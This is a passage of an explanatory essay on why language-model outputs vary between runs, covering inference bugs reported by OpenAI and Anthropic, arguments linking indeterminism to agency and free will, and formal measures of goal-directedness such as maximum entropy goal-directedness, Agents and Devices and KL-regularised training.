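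The fix made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Developers added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models, within the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But in January 2026, *LLM-42* found it poorly suited to everyday use, because one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut output by 56%.

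Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown from making output deterministic. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the software switches kernels as the load changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernel in advance. On two models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

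### Faults that changed the tokens

Rounding differences determine which token is picked when the model's top candidates have nearly equal scores. Software faults can produce tokens with very low scores, or corrupt the scores themselves.

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to answer users with gibberish. The Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported nonexistent words and incomplete sentences. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the model picks numbers that stand for tokens, and a change meant to improve the service had introduced a bug that made those numbers slightly wrong. Tokens with neighbouring numbers need not have related meanings, so a small numerical error can replace a word with an unrelated one. OpenAI traced the bug to kernels that gave incorrect results on certain chip configurations.

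Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse that August and September. The first sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic. Anthropic reports that this bug made answers worse but does not report a specific error in picking tokens. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

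The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. The bug also caused obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault made the most likely token disappear. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. An earlier fault, which Anthropic found in December 2024, had sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, because two parts of the calculation worked at different levels of precision and identified different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround, which also happened to hide the bug in the approximate method. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause of the earlier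 fault, and this exposed the bug. Whether the bug appeared could depend on which operations ran before it, or even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Someone who saw only the Thai greeting might suspect a joke or a hidden message. One way to avoid that mistake, as the first section explained, is to look up the score the model gave the token before the draw. This would have worked for the third bug, since the log would show that a much more likely token was missing. For the second bug, the score itself was wrong, so a better check is to run the same weights and context on working hardware and see whether the greeting is still likely.

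Anthropic adds that its tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A stray Thai word in a reply is evidence of the fault, but if the reply then returns to the user's question, that is some evidence that the rest of the process still tends towards answering it.

### Whether unrepeatable computation could support agency

Engineers treat all this variation as a defect. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues propose in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025) that it may instead be a basis for agency. They work partly in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and hardware.

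1. In a fully deterministic program, the starting conditions and the rules fix everything that happens, so there is no room for meaning to make a difference.
2. Anyone can stop such a program, copy it and restart it without loss. It has nothing at stake, unlike a living thing, which has to keep itself going.
3. Large language models do not repeat themselves exactly, even under supposedly deterministic settings. Small numerical differences arise and the network amplifies them, so each run is unique and in that sense "mortal".
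4. Models of this kind may therefore have one of the properties that agency needs.

Karelin and colleagues grant that indeterminism alone is not enough. They propose a test that requires a system to have intrinsic, irreducible randomness and still produce meaningful output that fits the context. A system fails the test if someone can remove its randomness without affecting its behaviour, because the randomness then plays no constructive role.

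Karelin and colleagues attribute the variation to the arbitrary order in which parallel hardware works, and never discuss batch size. If Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariance result is right, the rounding differences come from the other requests on the server. They would then be neither intrinsic nor irreducible, because anyone who controlled the batch could repeat the run.

The removability condition is best read as requiring that removing randomness make the system less coherent or less able to adapt. If any change in behaviour counted, every random system would meet the condition, because removing randomness always stops behaviour from varying. The Feynman experiment suggests that rounding noise fails the condition. Without the noise, the model still produced a full-length answer, and nothing in the method reduced its information about the prompt. The evidence is incomplete, because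 the company counted distinct answers and did not compare their quality.

Training experiments also provide evidence against the idea that this noise is useful. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a second program, the trainer, recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in them, then adjusts the model to favour the better answers. If the two programs round differently, the trainer works from slightly wrong probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's performance collapsed partway through training unless the trainer corrected for this mismatch. When both programs computed identical numbers, training was stable without the correction. Xin and colleagues found the same contrast. These experiments removed only the rounding differences, not the random draws by which a model produces different answers to learn from.

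Karelin and colleagues have a better case for other kinds of randomness. They cite work from 1995 in which researchers added noise to a simulated environment so that robot controllers developed there would also work in the real world, and they suggest that noise in training data and in learning may have helped language models in a similar way. Batch-invariant kernels are not evidence against this suggestion. But even if it is right, it doesn't show that noise makes a model an agent when it runs.

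Their proposal also has the odd consequence that a server's operator could add or remove a supposed ingredient of agency by changing one setting, without changing the model's weights, its instructions or the substance of most of its answers.

### Luck and control

Suppose the rounding differences were truly undetermined. Philosophers of free will have long debated whether indeterminism helps to make actions free. Libertarians in this debate hold that people sometimes act freely, and that they could not do so if the past and the laws of nature fixed all their actions. Their opponents reply with the luck objection, which can be illustrated with an example from Kane's *Free Will*. Jane thinks for a long time about where to spend a vacation and chooses Hawaii over Colorado. If her choice was undetermined, exactly the same thoughts and desires could have ended in her choosing Colorado. The Stanford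 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* spells out the objection that nothing about the agent before the choice accounts for the difference, so the difference is a matter of luck, and nobody is responsible for a matter of luck.

Robert Kane is a libertarian but accepts part of this. He describes an assassin who aims at a prime minister but hits an aide because of an undetermined twitch in the arm. The shot was undetermined and could have gone otherwise, but the assassin had no voluntary control over the miss, so being undetermined is not enough for control.

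Kane replies that chance doesn't exclude responsibility either. A man in a rage brings his arm down on a glass table, meaning to break it, and undetermined events in his nerves leave it open whether he will hit hard enough. If the table breaks, he can hardly say that chance did it. Kane also imagines three assassins who had a 50%, an 80% and a 100% chance of hitting their target. If all three succeed, they are equally guilty, although they had different degrees of control. Chance was an obstacle they overcame, and their efforts caused the result.

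Free choice needs more, because the assassins wanted only one outcome. Kane's main case is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. Kane proposes that she is trying to make both choices at once, and that each effort creates the undetermined noise that hinders the other. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons she had, and she accepts the result as her own.

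Critics doubt that anyone can try to make a specific choice, rather than just try to decide, and they consider it irrational to try to make two incompatible choices. Kane replies that this can be rational when both motives matter deeply to the person. A harder objection, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that breaking the table was free only if the effort to break it was free, so Kane's account must explain what makes the two efforts to choose free. Kane appeals to the character that people form through earlier free choices, but this cannot explain the first such choice. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues more generally that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from outcomes that someone has openly randomised.

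Even if Kane is right about people, his reply does not extend to rounding error. A shop agent might find a refund and a replacement almost equally likely because the refund policy gives some support to each, which looks a little like the businesswoman's conflict. But her noise comes from her own competing motives, while the agent's comes from how many other people are using the server. The agent's noise is more like the assassin's twitch, but even more external, because the twitch was in the assassin's own arm.

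The broken table example is still relevant to whether such an agent has a goal. The man had a real aim, although chance affected whether he achieved it. Similarly, rounding error could determine whether the agent offers a refund or a replacement, while everything else it does is aimed at resolving the complaint.

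## A mouse that moves at random: measuring whether behaviour has a goal

A system that acts partly at random can still have a goal, but the randomness makes it harder to establish that it has one. Checking whether its behaviour maximises some utility function, a numerical score over outcomes or actions, does not settle the question, because all behaviour maximises some utility function.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed in 2018 that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Suppose we know what a system would do after every possible history h. Let U(h, a) be 1 if a is the action the system would take after h, and 0 for any other action. The system then scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It maximises the function that rewards those exact twitches, but it doesn't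 seem to be trying to achieve anything.

Shah was responding to some people's argument that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals because it would act as a maximiser. The argument starts from the idea, described in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that you do best by assigning consistent numerical values to the things you care about and maximising the expected total. The conclusion does not follow, because the twitching robot is also a maximiser. AI Impacts makes the weaker claim that coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour.

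Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, added that if some of an agent's actions are random, they will eventually contradict any simple utility function. A function that fits everything the agent has done must therefore grow more complex the longer the agent runs, even if the agent itself is very simple.

### Counting the bits in a goal

Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin 100 times, stepping left for heads and right for tails. Recording its steps takes 100 bits, one per toss. Specifying a utility function that ranks this exact sequence above all others also takes about 100 bits, because there are 2^100 possible sequences. The instruction to do whatever scores highest takes a few more. Describing the robot's behaviour in terms of this supposed goal is therefore no shorter than listing its steps, and it doesn't help predict toss 101.

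A few sequences are exceptions, such as 100 heads in a row, which has a very short description. But there are fewer than 2^90 descriptions shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 100 flips can have a description that short.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, uses this kind of comparison to define goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a utility maximiser. For the twitching robot, one program could print "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of each possible movement, and pick the one that the utility function ranks highest, which is always a twitch. The second program is longer and predicts no better. For a chess program like Dennett's, the predictor that treats it as a utility maximiser is usually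 the shorter one.

One objection is that most software doesn't use true randomness. If the robot's steps come from a pseudo-random number generator, the generator's code and seed determine every step, and a utility function can reward whatever step the generator produces. For 100 steps, the code would probably take more than 100 bits, but for a million steps it would be far shorter than a record of them. Ngo's claim that the function must keep growing therefore holds if the steps are truly random. It also holds in practice for an observer who cannot work out the generator and its seed, but not for someone who has both.

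Even so, a goal adds nothing to the explanation of the robot's behaviour, because the short utility function contains the generator, and anyone who has the generator can predict the robot without mentioning utility. For the robot to have a goal, the utility function must not only be short but also make the whole description shorter than the best description without a goal.

"Best description" can also mean the one that takes the least time or computation to use, which depends on who is using it. Shah replied that many people without technical knowledge can best predict their laptops by treating them as having goals, and asked whether those people should worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to inferring danger from the definition. It is weaker against the version based on program length, which depends on the choice of programming language but not on the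 observer's skill.

### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues avoid triviality in another way. With their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, the user chooses which outcomes the utility function scores and can leave out the system's own actions. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with a block of cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility function depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, with a score of +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

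To test how well this goal predicts the mouse's moves, we need to know what a mouse with this goal would do, and such a mouse might be clumsy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form, known as a Boltzmann policy:

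π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here s is what the mouse sees, d is a move, and E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that move. The formula is the softmax used in token sampling, with utilities in place of logits. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β increases it comes closer to always making the better move.

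The goal-directedness of the mouse's actual policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible moves. In other words, we choose the β that best fits the mouse and take the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the moves the mouse made. Then we subtract what we would have got by guessing uniformly. If there are several decisions, we add up the differences.

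Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A uniform guess gets log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the model can predict every move with certainty, so the average log-probability is 0 and the mouse scores 0.69.

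| Chance of heading for the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The scores also show how much assuming a goal shortens a description of the moves. A score of 0.19 is a saving of about 0.28 bits per move. If we know where the cheese was in 100 trials, we can record the 0.8 mouse's moves in about 72 bits instead of 100, plus a few bits to state the goal once. Assuming a goal doesn't shorten the record of the coin-tossing robot's moves. So the 0.8 mouse's behaviour is partly random, but assuming a goal still helps to predict it.

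Predictable behaviour can still get a low score. A mouse that always turns left is predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, and its moves don't depend on where the cheese is. The best-fitting β is 0, so its goal-directedness towards the cheese is 0, the same as for a mouse that moves at random.

The score ranges from 0 to the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of moves available at each decision. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two moves but about 13.9 for ten choices among four moves each, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading the score as how much evidence there is for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it. They also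 prove that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot influence.

The table is symmetrical because β can be negative, so a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that always missing the cheese is no more likely by accident than always finding it. Giving a negative score to policies that do worse than chance would distinguish the two cases.

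They also tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to walk past a cliff in a wind that sometimes blew it an extra square towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score on the measure fell towards 0. In a second test, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal region. Optimal agents then scored lower for that goal, because success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for a goal when many policies do well at the task.

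The result depends heavily on which outcomes the user chooses. If the utility function may score the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which brings back the triviality problem. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs, since setting the temperature to zero would maximise the score whatever the text was about. A low score can also mislead, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. Computing the score requires running different policies in the system's surroundings, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. Later researchers have developed other tests of goal-directedness for language-model agents.

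### Agents and devices

The mouse's score compares a goal with pure chance. But the robot that always twitches is not moving by chance either, and a simple mechanical rule describes it better than a goal would. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with such rules. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. They start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability, then use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour:

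P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand. M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. In principle, a description of ℓ bits can have a weight of 2^−ℓ, so longer descriptions count for less.

Their test system was a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, while a device chose each move from its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 10^14 different rules. Both could make mistakes. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability of the triangle's path under each kind of description, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

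| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counted as an agent, because its balloon was difficult to reach and no simple rule explained its path well. The triangle that changed its mind counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to switch partway. With a fixed goal, the agent figure would have been 92.1 and the triangle would have counted as a device. Each switch makes the agent description less probable, so a goal that changed at every step would explain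 nothing. An onlooker who says that a system has unpredictable goals therefore needs each goal to last long enough to predict some of the system's behaviour.

The method gives the random path a probability of 0.92 of coming from a device. It assumes that every path comes from a device or an agent and has no category for chance, so this result means only that the device description fit better than the agent description, not that the mouse was following a rule. Giving each of the four moves a probability of ¼ would have scored 100 × log 4 = 138.6, which is better than either description.

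Agents in this sense do not have to plan ahead. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which picks strong moves in the board game Go without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

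A deeper problem with the comparison is that a program containing a goal and a method for pursuing it also turns inputs into outputs, so it is also a device. If the device descriptions include every possible program, the agent description can't be much shorter than the best device description. The difference is at most the length of the code that turns goals into actions. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting a program's running time, which limits this effect.

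*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reports testing its method only in small grid worlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises the more basic question of whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in this way even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), recommends studying even thermostats as if they were agents, whether or not they really are. That recommendation fits the results above if we read the probability of 0.92 as a comparison of two sets of descriptions. It is harder to accept for a realist, who thinks that a system either has an internal state representing its goal or does not.

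### Separating goals from mistakes

Suppose the mouse always runs away from the cheese. It would behave this way if it disliked cheese and was good at avoiding it, but also if it loved cheese and was so confused that it always did the opposite of what would get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer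 knows what the agent would do in every situation.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails. Any pair of planner and reward has to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces this policy.
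- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The second pair uses Shah's trivial utility function. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that explains the same behaviour, in which the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This version is barely longer than the original, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's real preferences from their exact opposites.

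They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number will shift what someone is willing to pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. To find it, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions.

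The measures discussed above make such assumptions too. MacDermott and colleagues assume that an agent's errors follow a Boltzmann policy, while Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action except for occasional random lapses. Both treat errors as noise, which works for the 0.8 mouse because its misses follow no pattern. But an agent that makes the same mistake every time looks as if it wanted the result. The measure that allows negative β gives the same score to a mouse that dislikes cheese and one that is perversely bad at getting it.

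Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore limits what behaviour alone can establish, but the scores still distinguish the 0.8 mouse, whose moves depend on where the cheese is, from the coin-tossing robot, whose moves do not. To say what the mouse wants, one has to assume something about how it makes mistakes or look at how it works inside.

### When the best policy is random

So far, randomness has counted as falling short of a goal. It can also be part of the best way to meet an objective, and a common form of reinforcement learning is an example. Left unchecked, reinforcement learning gives up all variety. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone makes the model's distribution collapse. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from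 before this stage of training. The model π is then trained to maximise

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for each prompt x, where y is an answer and r(x, y) is its reward. The KL divergence, Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β means a heavier penalty, so β makes the policy more random here, whereas it made the mouse less random.

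*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, we add a term λ(Σ_y π(y) − 1) to the objective, then set its derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and therefore

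π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

If the reference model gives two answers equally often, with rewards 1 and 0, and β = 1, their weights are ½ × e = 1.36 and ½ × 1 = 0.5. The better answer then gets a probability of 73% and the worse one 27%, so a perfectly trained model would give the worse answer in more than a quarter of its runs. Always giving the better answer would bring a reward of 1 but a penalty of log 2 = 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The 73–27 mixture has an average reward of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 0.62. Even the unchanged reference model does better than always giving the better answer, with an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty.

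The 27% comes from the choice of β. At β = 0.1, the worse answer would appear about once in 22,000 runs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with common settings, such as a weak penalty, the best policy itself tends to concentrate on few answers. Equal rewards do not restore variety either. If one of two correct answers is nine times as likely as the other under the reference model, both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and the ratio stays at nine to one.

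Korbak and Perez instead interpret the best policy as the result of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. They doubt that reinforcement learning is a good framework for thinking about this kind of training. On their reading, the worse answer keeps a 27% probability because the evidence against it was weak, rather than because some reward is given up to keep the model close to the reference. Both readings give the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from the model's answers which is right. Either way, the answers can be random even if training has fully met its objective, though that objective is the developers' and the model need not have it as a goal of its own.

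### Why logits are not a measure of wants

The best policy in penalised training has the same mathematical form as the mouse's Boltzmann policy, which is the special case where the reference is uniform. The softmax has this form too. The shared form is not enough to show that a model's logits are its utilities, or that the model wants the tokens with high logits. Physicists use the same formula for the energies of particles without concluding that the particles want low energy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the formula through statistical physics, control theory and several branches of machine learning, where researchers often rediscovered it independently.

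*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function. A Q-function gives the total future reward to expect from each possible next action, and the "soft" version adjusts this for the penalty. The result is not evidence that a model has a goal, because it also holds for a model with random weights that produces gibberish. It extends Shah's construction to systems that act at random. One can always work backwards from their probabilities to a reward that makes those probabilities optimal. Rafailov and colleagues use the result to design training methods that make the implied reward match what people prefer.

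Even if training brought a model exactly to the optimum, its logits would not reveal the reward. Only the gaps between logits matter, so the shop agent's logits of 2 for looking up the order and 1 for passing the case on could just as well be 12 and 11, and it would make no sense to say that the agent wanted the first twice as much. Without knowing β, we can't infer the size of the reward differences from the gaps either, because the probabilities depend only on the ratio r/β. A reward gap of 1 with β = 1 gives the same 73–27 split as a gap of 10 with β = 10.

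The reference model can even make a lower-reward answer more likely than a higher-reward one. Suppose it gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rewards are 0 for the common answer and 1 for the rare one. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the trained model still gives the common answer 77% of the time. That answer may be likely only because people often write it. Recovering the difference in rewards requires comparing the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's and knowing β.

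## A chess master's moves: unpredictable actions, predictable result

A casual chess player cannot predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, but can be nearly certain that he will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used this example in 2008 to distinguish the unpredictability of a skilled agent from that of a random process. He argued that anyone who could predict all of Kasparov's moves would play at least as well as Kasparov, because they could predict his move in their position and play it.

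A weak player still knows something about Kasparov's moves. Kasparov is more likely to start by advancing the king's pawn than the pawn in front of the king's knight, and will not make a move that allows an obvious checkmate. The weak player can be less sure that Kasparov won't leave the queen where the opponent can take it, because the sacrifice may have a purpose the weak player has missed.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky would guess the same moves for both players, since all he can do is look for the best move he can find. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore affects only his prediction of who wins, not his predictions of single moves. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict the turn at any junction, but he would be just as confident of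 arriving if the trip began in another part of the city. His confidence comes from knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

### A machine that plays from the forecast

A forecast is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, giving each a probability of 1/37 is calibrated, because he will play exactly one of them. Yudkowsky's forecast would be more informative, since it would give obvious blunders a lower probability. Suppose it is also calibrated, and a computer plays chess by drawing each move at random from Yudkowsky's forecast of what Kasparov would do.

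Yudkowsky's forecast of the machine's move is then the same as his forecast of Kasparov's on every turn. Yet he would easily beat the machine and lose badly to Kasparov. The machine is even worse at chess than Yudkowsky because it relies only on his knowledge and plays the move he thinks is best only some of the time, whereas he would always play it.

Identical forecasts can go with very different results. Suppose that at 20 points in a game, Yudkowsky sees two reasonable moves and gives each a 50% chance of being played. One of them loses. Kasparov can tell which, and always plays the other. The forecast is calibrated, because half of the moves that Yudkowsky rated at 50% get played. The machine also plays half of them, but it chooses without regard to which moves lose, so it avoids all 20 losing moves only about once in a million games (2^20 ≈ 1,050,000).

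This is why Yudkowsky expects a blunder when the machine makes a move he thought very unlikely, but when Kasparov makes one, he expects that Kasparov has seen something he hasn't.

The thought experiment shows that an observer can be equally uncertain about the actions of two systems even when one has far more control over the outcome. So an observer who knows only how surprising an assistant's actions are cannot tell whether it is pursuing a goal.

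However, the equality holds only one move at a time. If someone could multiply Yudkowsky's forecasts through every possible course of the game, they would give Kasparov and the machine the same chance of winning, which contradicts his confident predictions about who wins. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this situation arises only because he cannot work out everything his beliefs imply. The same is true of every human chess player, but it means the example concerns observers with limited powers of calculation.

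### Why a predictable result is not enough

One reader objected that an opponent who picks legal moves at random is also unpredictable, yet you can be confident that you will win. The more surprising the opponent's moves are, the more confident you become. So unpredictable moves with a predictable result do not show that the player is steering towards that result.

The result must also be one that chance would rarely produce. Losing takes no skill, since a player who moves at random will lose to almost anyone, but beating even a weak player does, because very few of the ways a game can go lead to a win. The random player's defeat does show that the opponent is steering the game, because if both moved at random, nobody could predict the winner.

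The comments on *Belief in Intelligence* raise a similar problem. We cannot predict how a pinball will bounce, but we know that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Does that make gravity intelligent? One way to test this is to block or raise the hole. The ball then settles somewhere else, because it only rolls downhill from where it is. Another reader pointed out that water never flows over a small rise to reach a longer drop on the other side. By contrast, a driver who finds the airport road closed will drive away from the airport to reach it by another route.

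Changing the circumstances also rules out fixed recipes. A program that replays Kasparov's moves from a recorded win makes moves that chance would almost never produce, and it will win again if the opponent repeats the loser's moves. But it can't adapt when the opponent plays something different.

| Case | Predicted result | Would chance rarely produce it? | Does it survive changed circumstances? |
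|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov against a weak player | Kasparov wins | Yes | Yes |
| Random mover against a weak player | The random mover loses | No | Yes |
| Pinball | The ball ends in the hole | No | No |
| Replay of a recorded win | The replayed side wins | Yes | No |
| Thermostat set to 20°C | The room stays near 20°C | Yes, when the weather is cold | Yes, within the heater's power |

A reader who saw nothing strange in Yudkowsky's examples compared them to a thermostat. Nobody can predict when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. The reader said that control systems do this, and that we can recognise one from outside because the result stays the same while the actions vary.

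So a thermostat passes both tests. Passing them shows control over an outcome, but philosophers who require intentions or a metabolism would not accept that as agency. The tests also allow for degrees of control. Kasparov can win from a huge variety of positions and against almost any reply, while the thermostat can cope with little more than heat and cold. The rarity test resembles maximum entropy goal-directedness, which counts success at an easy task as weaker evidence of a goal.

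### Drawing moves from a forecast of human play

A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, works much like Yudkowsky's machine when it samples at a temperature of 1. It predicts what a human writer would put next and picks at random according to the predicted probabilities. When continuing a good mathematician's proof, it may pick a step that the mathematician would have known was wrong, and then build on it.

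The comparison is limited because Yudkowsky's machine uses one weak player's guesses about a strong one, whereas a language model learns from text that a great many people wrote. Later training can also change the probabilities to favour text that succeeds at a task over text that people are likely to write.

Chess offers a closer match. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program trained on 91 million online games to predict a human player's next move, given both players' ratings. (On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points out of 11.) When Allie sampled its moves from these predictions, it was roughly even with players rated below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400.

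Against opponents rated about 2500, which is grandmaster level, Allie performed at a rating of 2136. Always playing the most likely move raised this to 2260, and adding a search that looked further ahead in positions where a human would think longer raised it to 2528. Across all test positions, the version with search matched the human player's move 55.9% of the time, while the most likely move without search matched it 55.7% of the time. The two versions therefore resembled human players almost equally on average but differed by about 270 points in strength against experts, although the search did bring Allie's moves closer to those of experts.

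### Playing better than the players in the data

Sampling at random from a forecast wastes some of the information in it. In a separate project, *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that only imitates chess players could beat all the players it imitates. They trained three models on human games from the website Lichess, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models had about 50 million parameters and received the games as plain text, without ratings, a board or the rules. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, set to three reduced levels.

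At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the likeliest token, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded its ceiling. The model with the 1500 ceiling did not exceed it at any temperature.

The proposed explanation is that a low temperature makes the model take a majority vote among the players. Suppose that k players contribute equally to the data and that player i chooses moves with probabilities f_i. A model that imitates them perfectly learns the average:

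f̄ = (f_1 + … + f_k)/k

If R is the average quality of a player's moves, then drawing from f̄ gives

R(f̄) = (R(f_1) + … + R(f_k))/k

An average cannot be higher than its highest member, so in this setting a model that samples without changing the temperature cannot outperform the best player in its data.

At a low temperature, a model trained on the games of several players can play better than any of them. Suppose five players often face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite blunder, different for each player. When their play is averaged, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 60%/5 = 12%. A model that samples from this average finds the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. A model that always takes the most likely move finds it every time, even though each player's own most likely move is a blunder.

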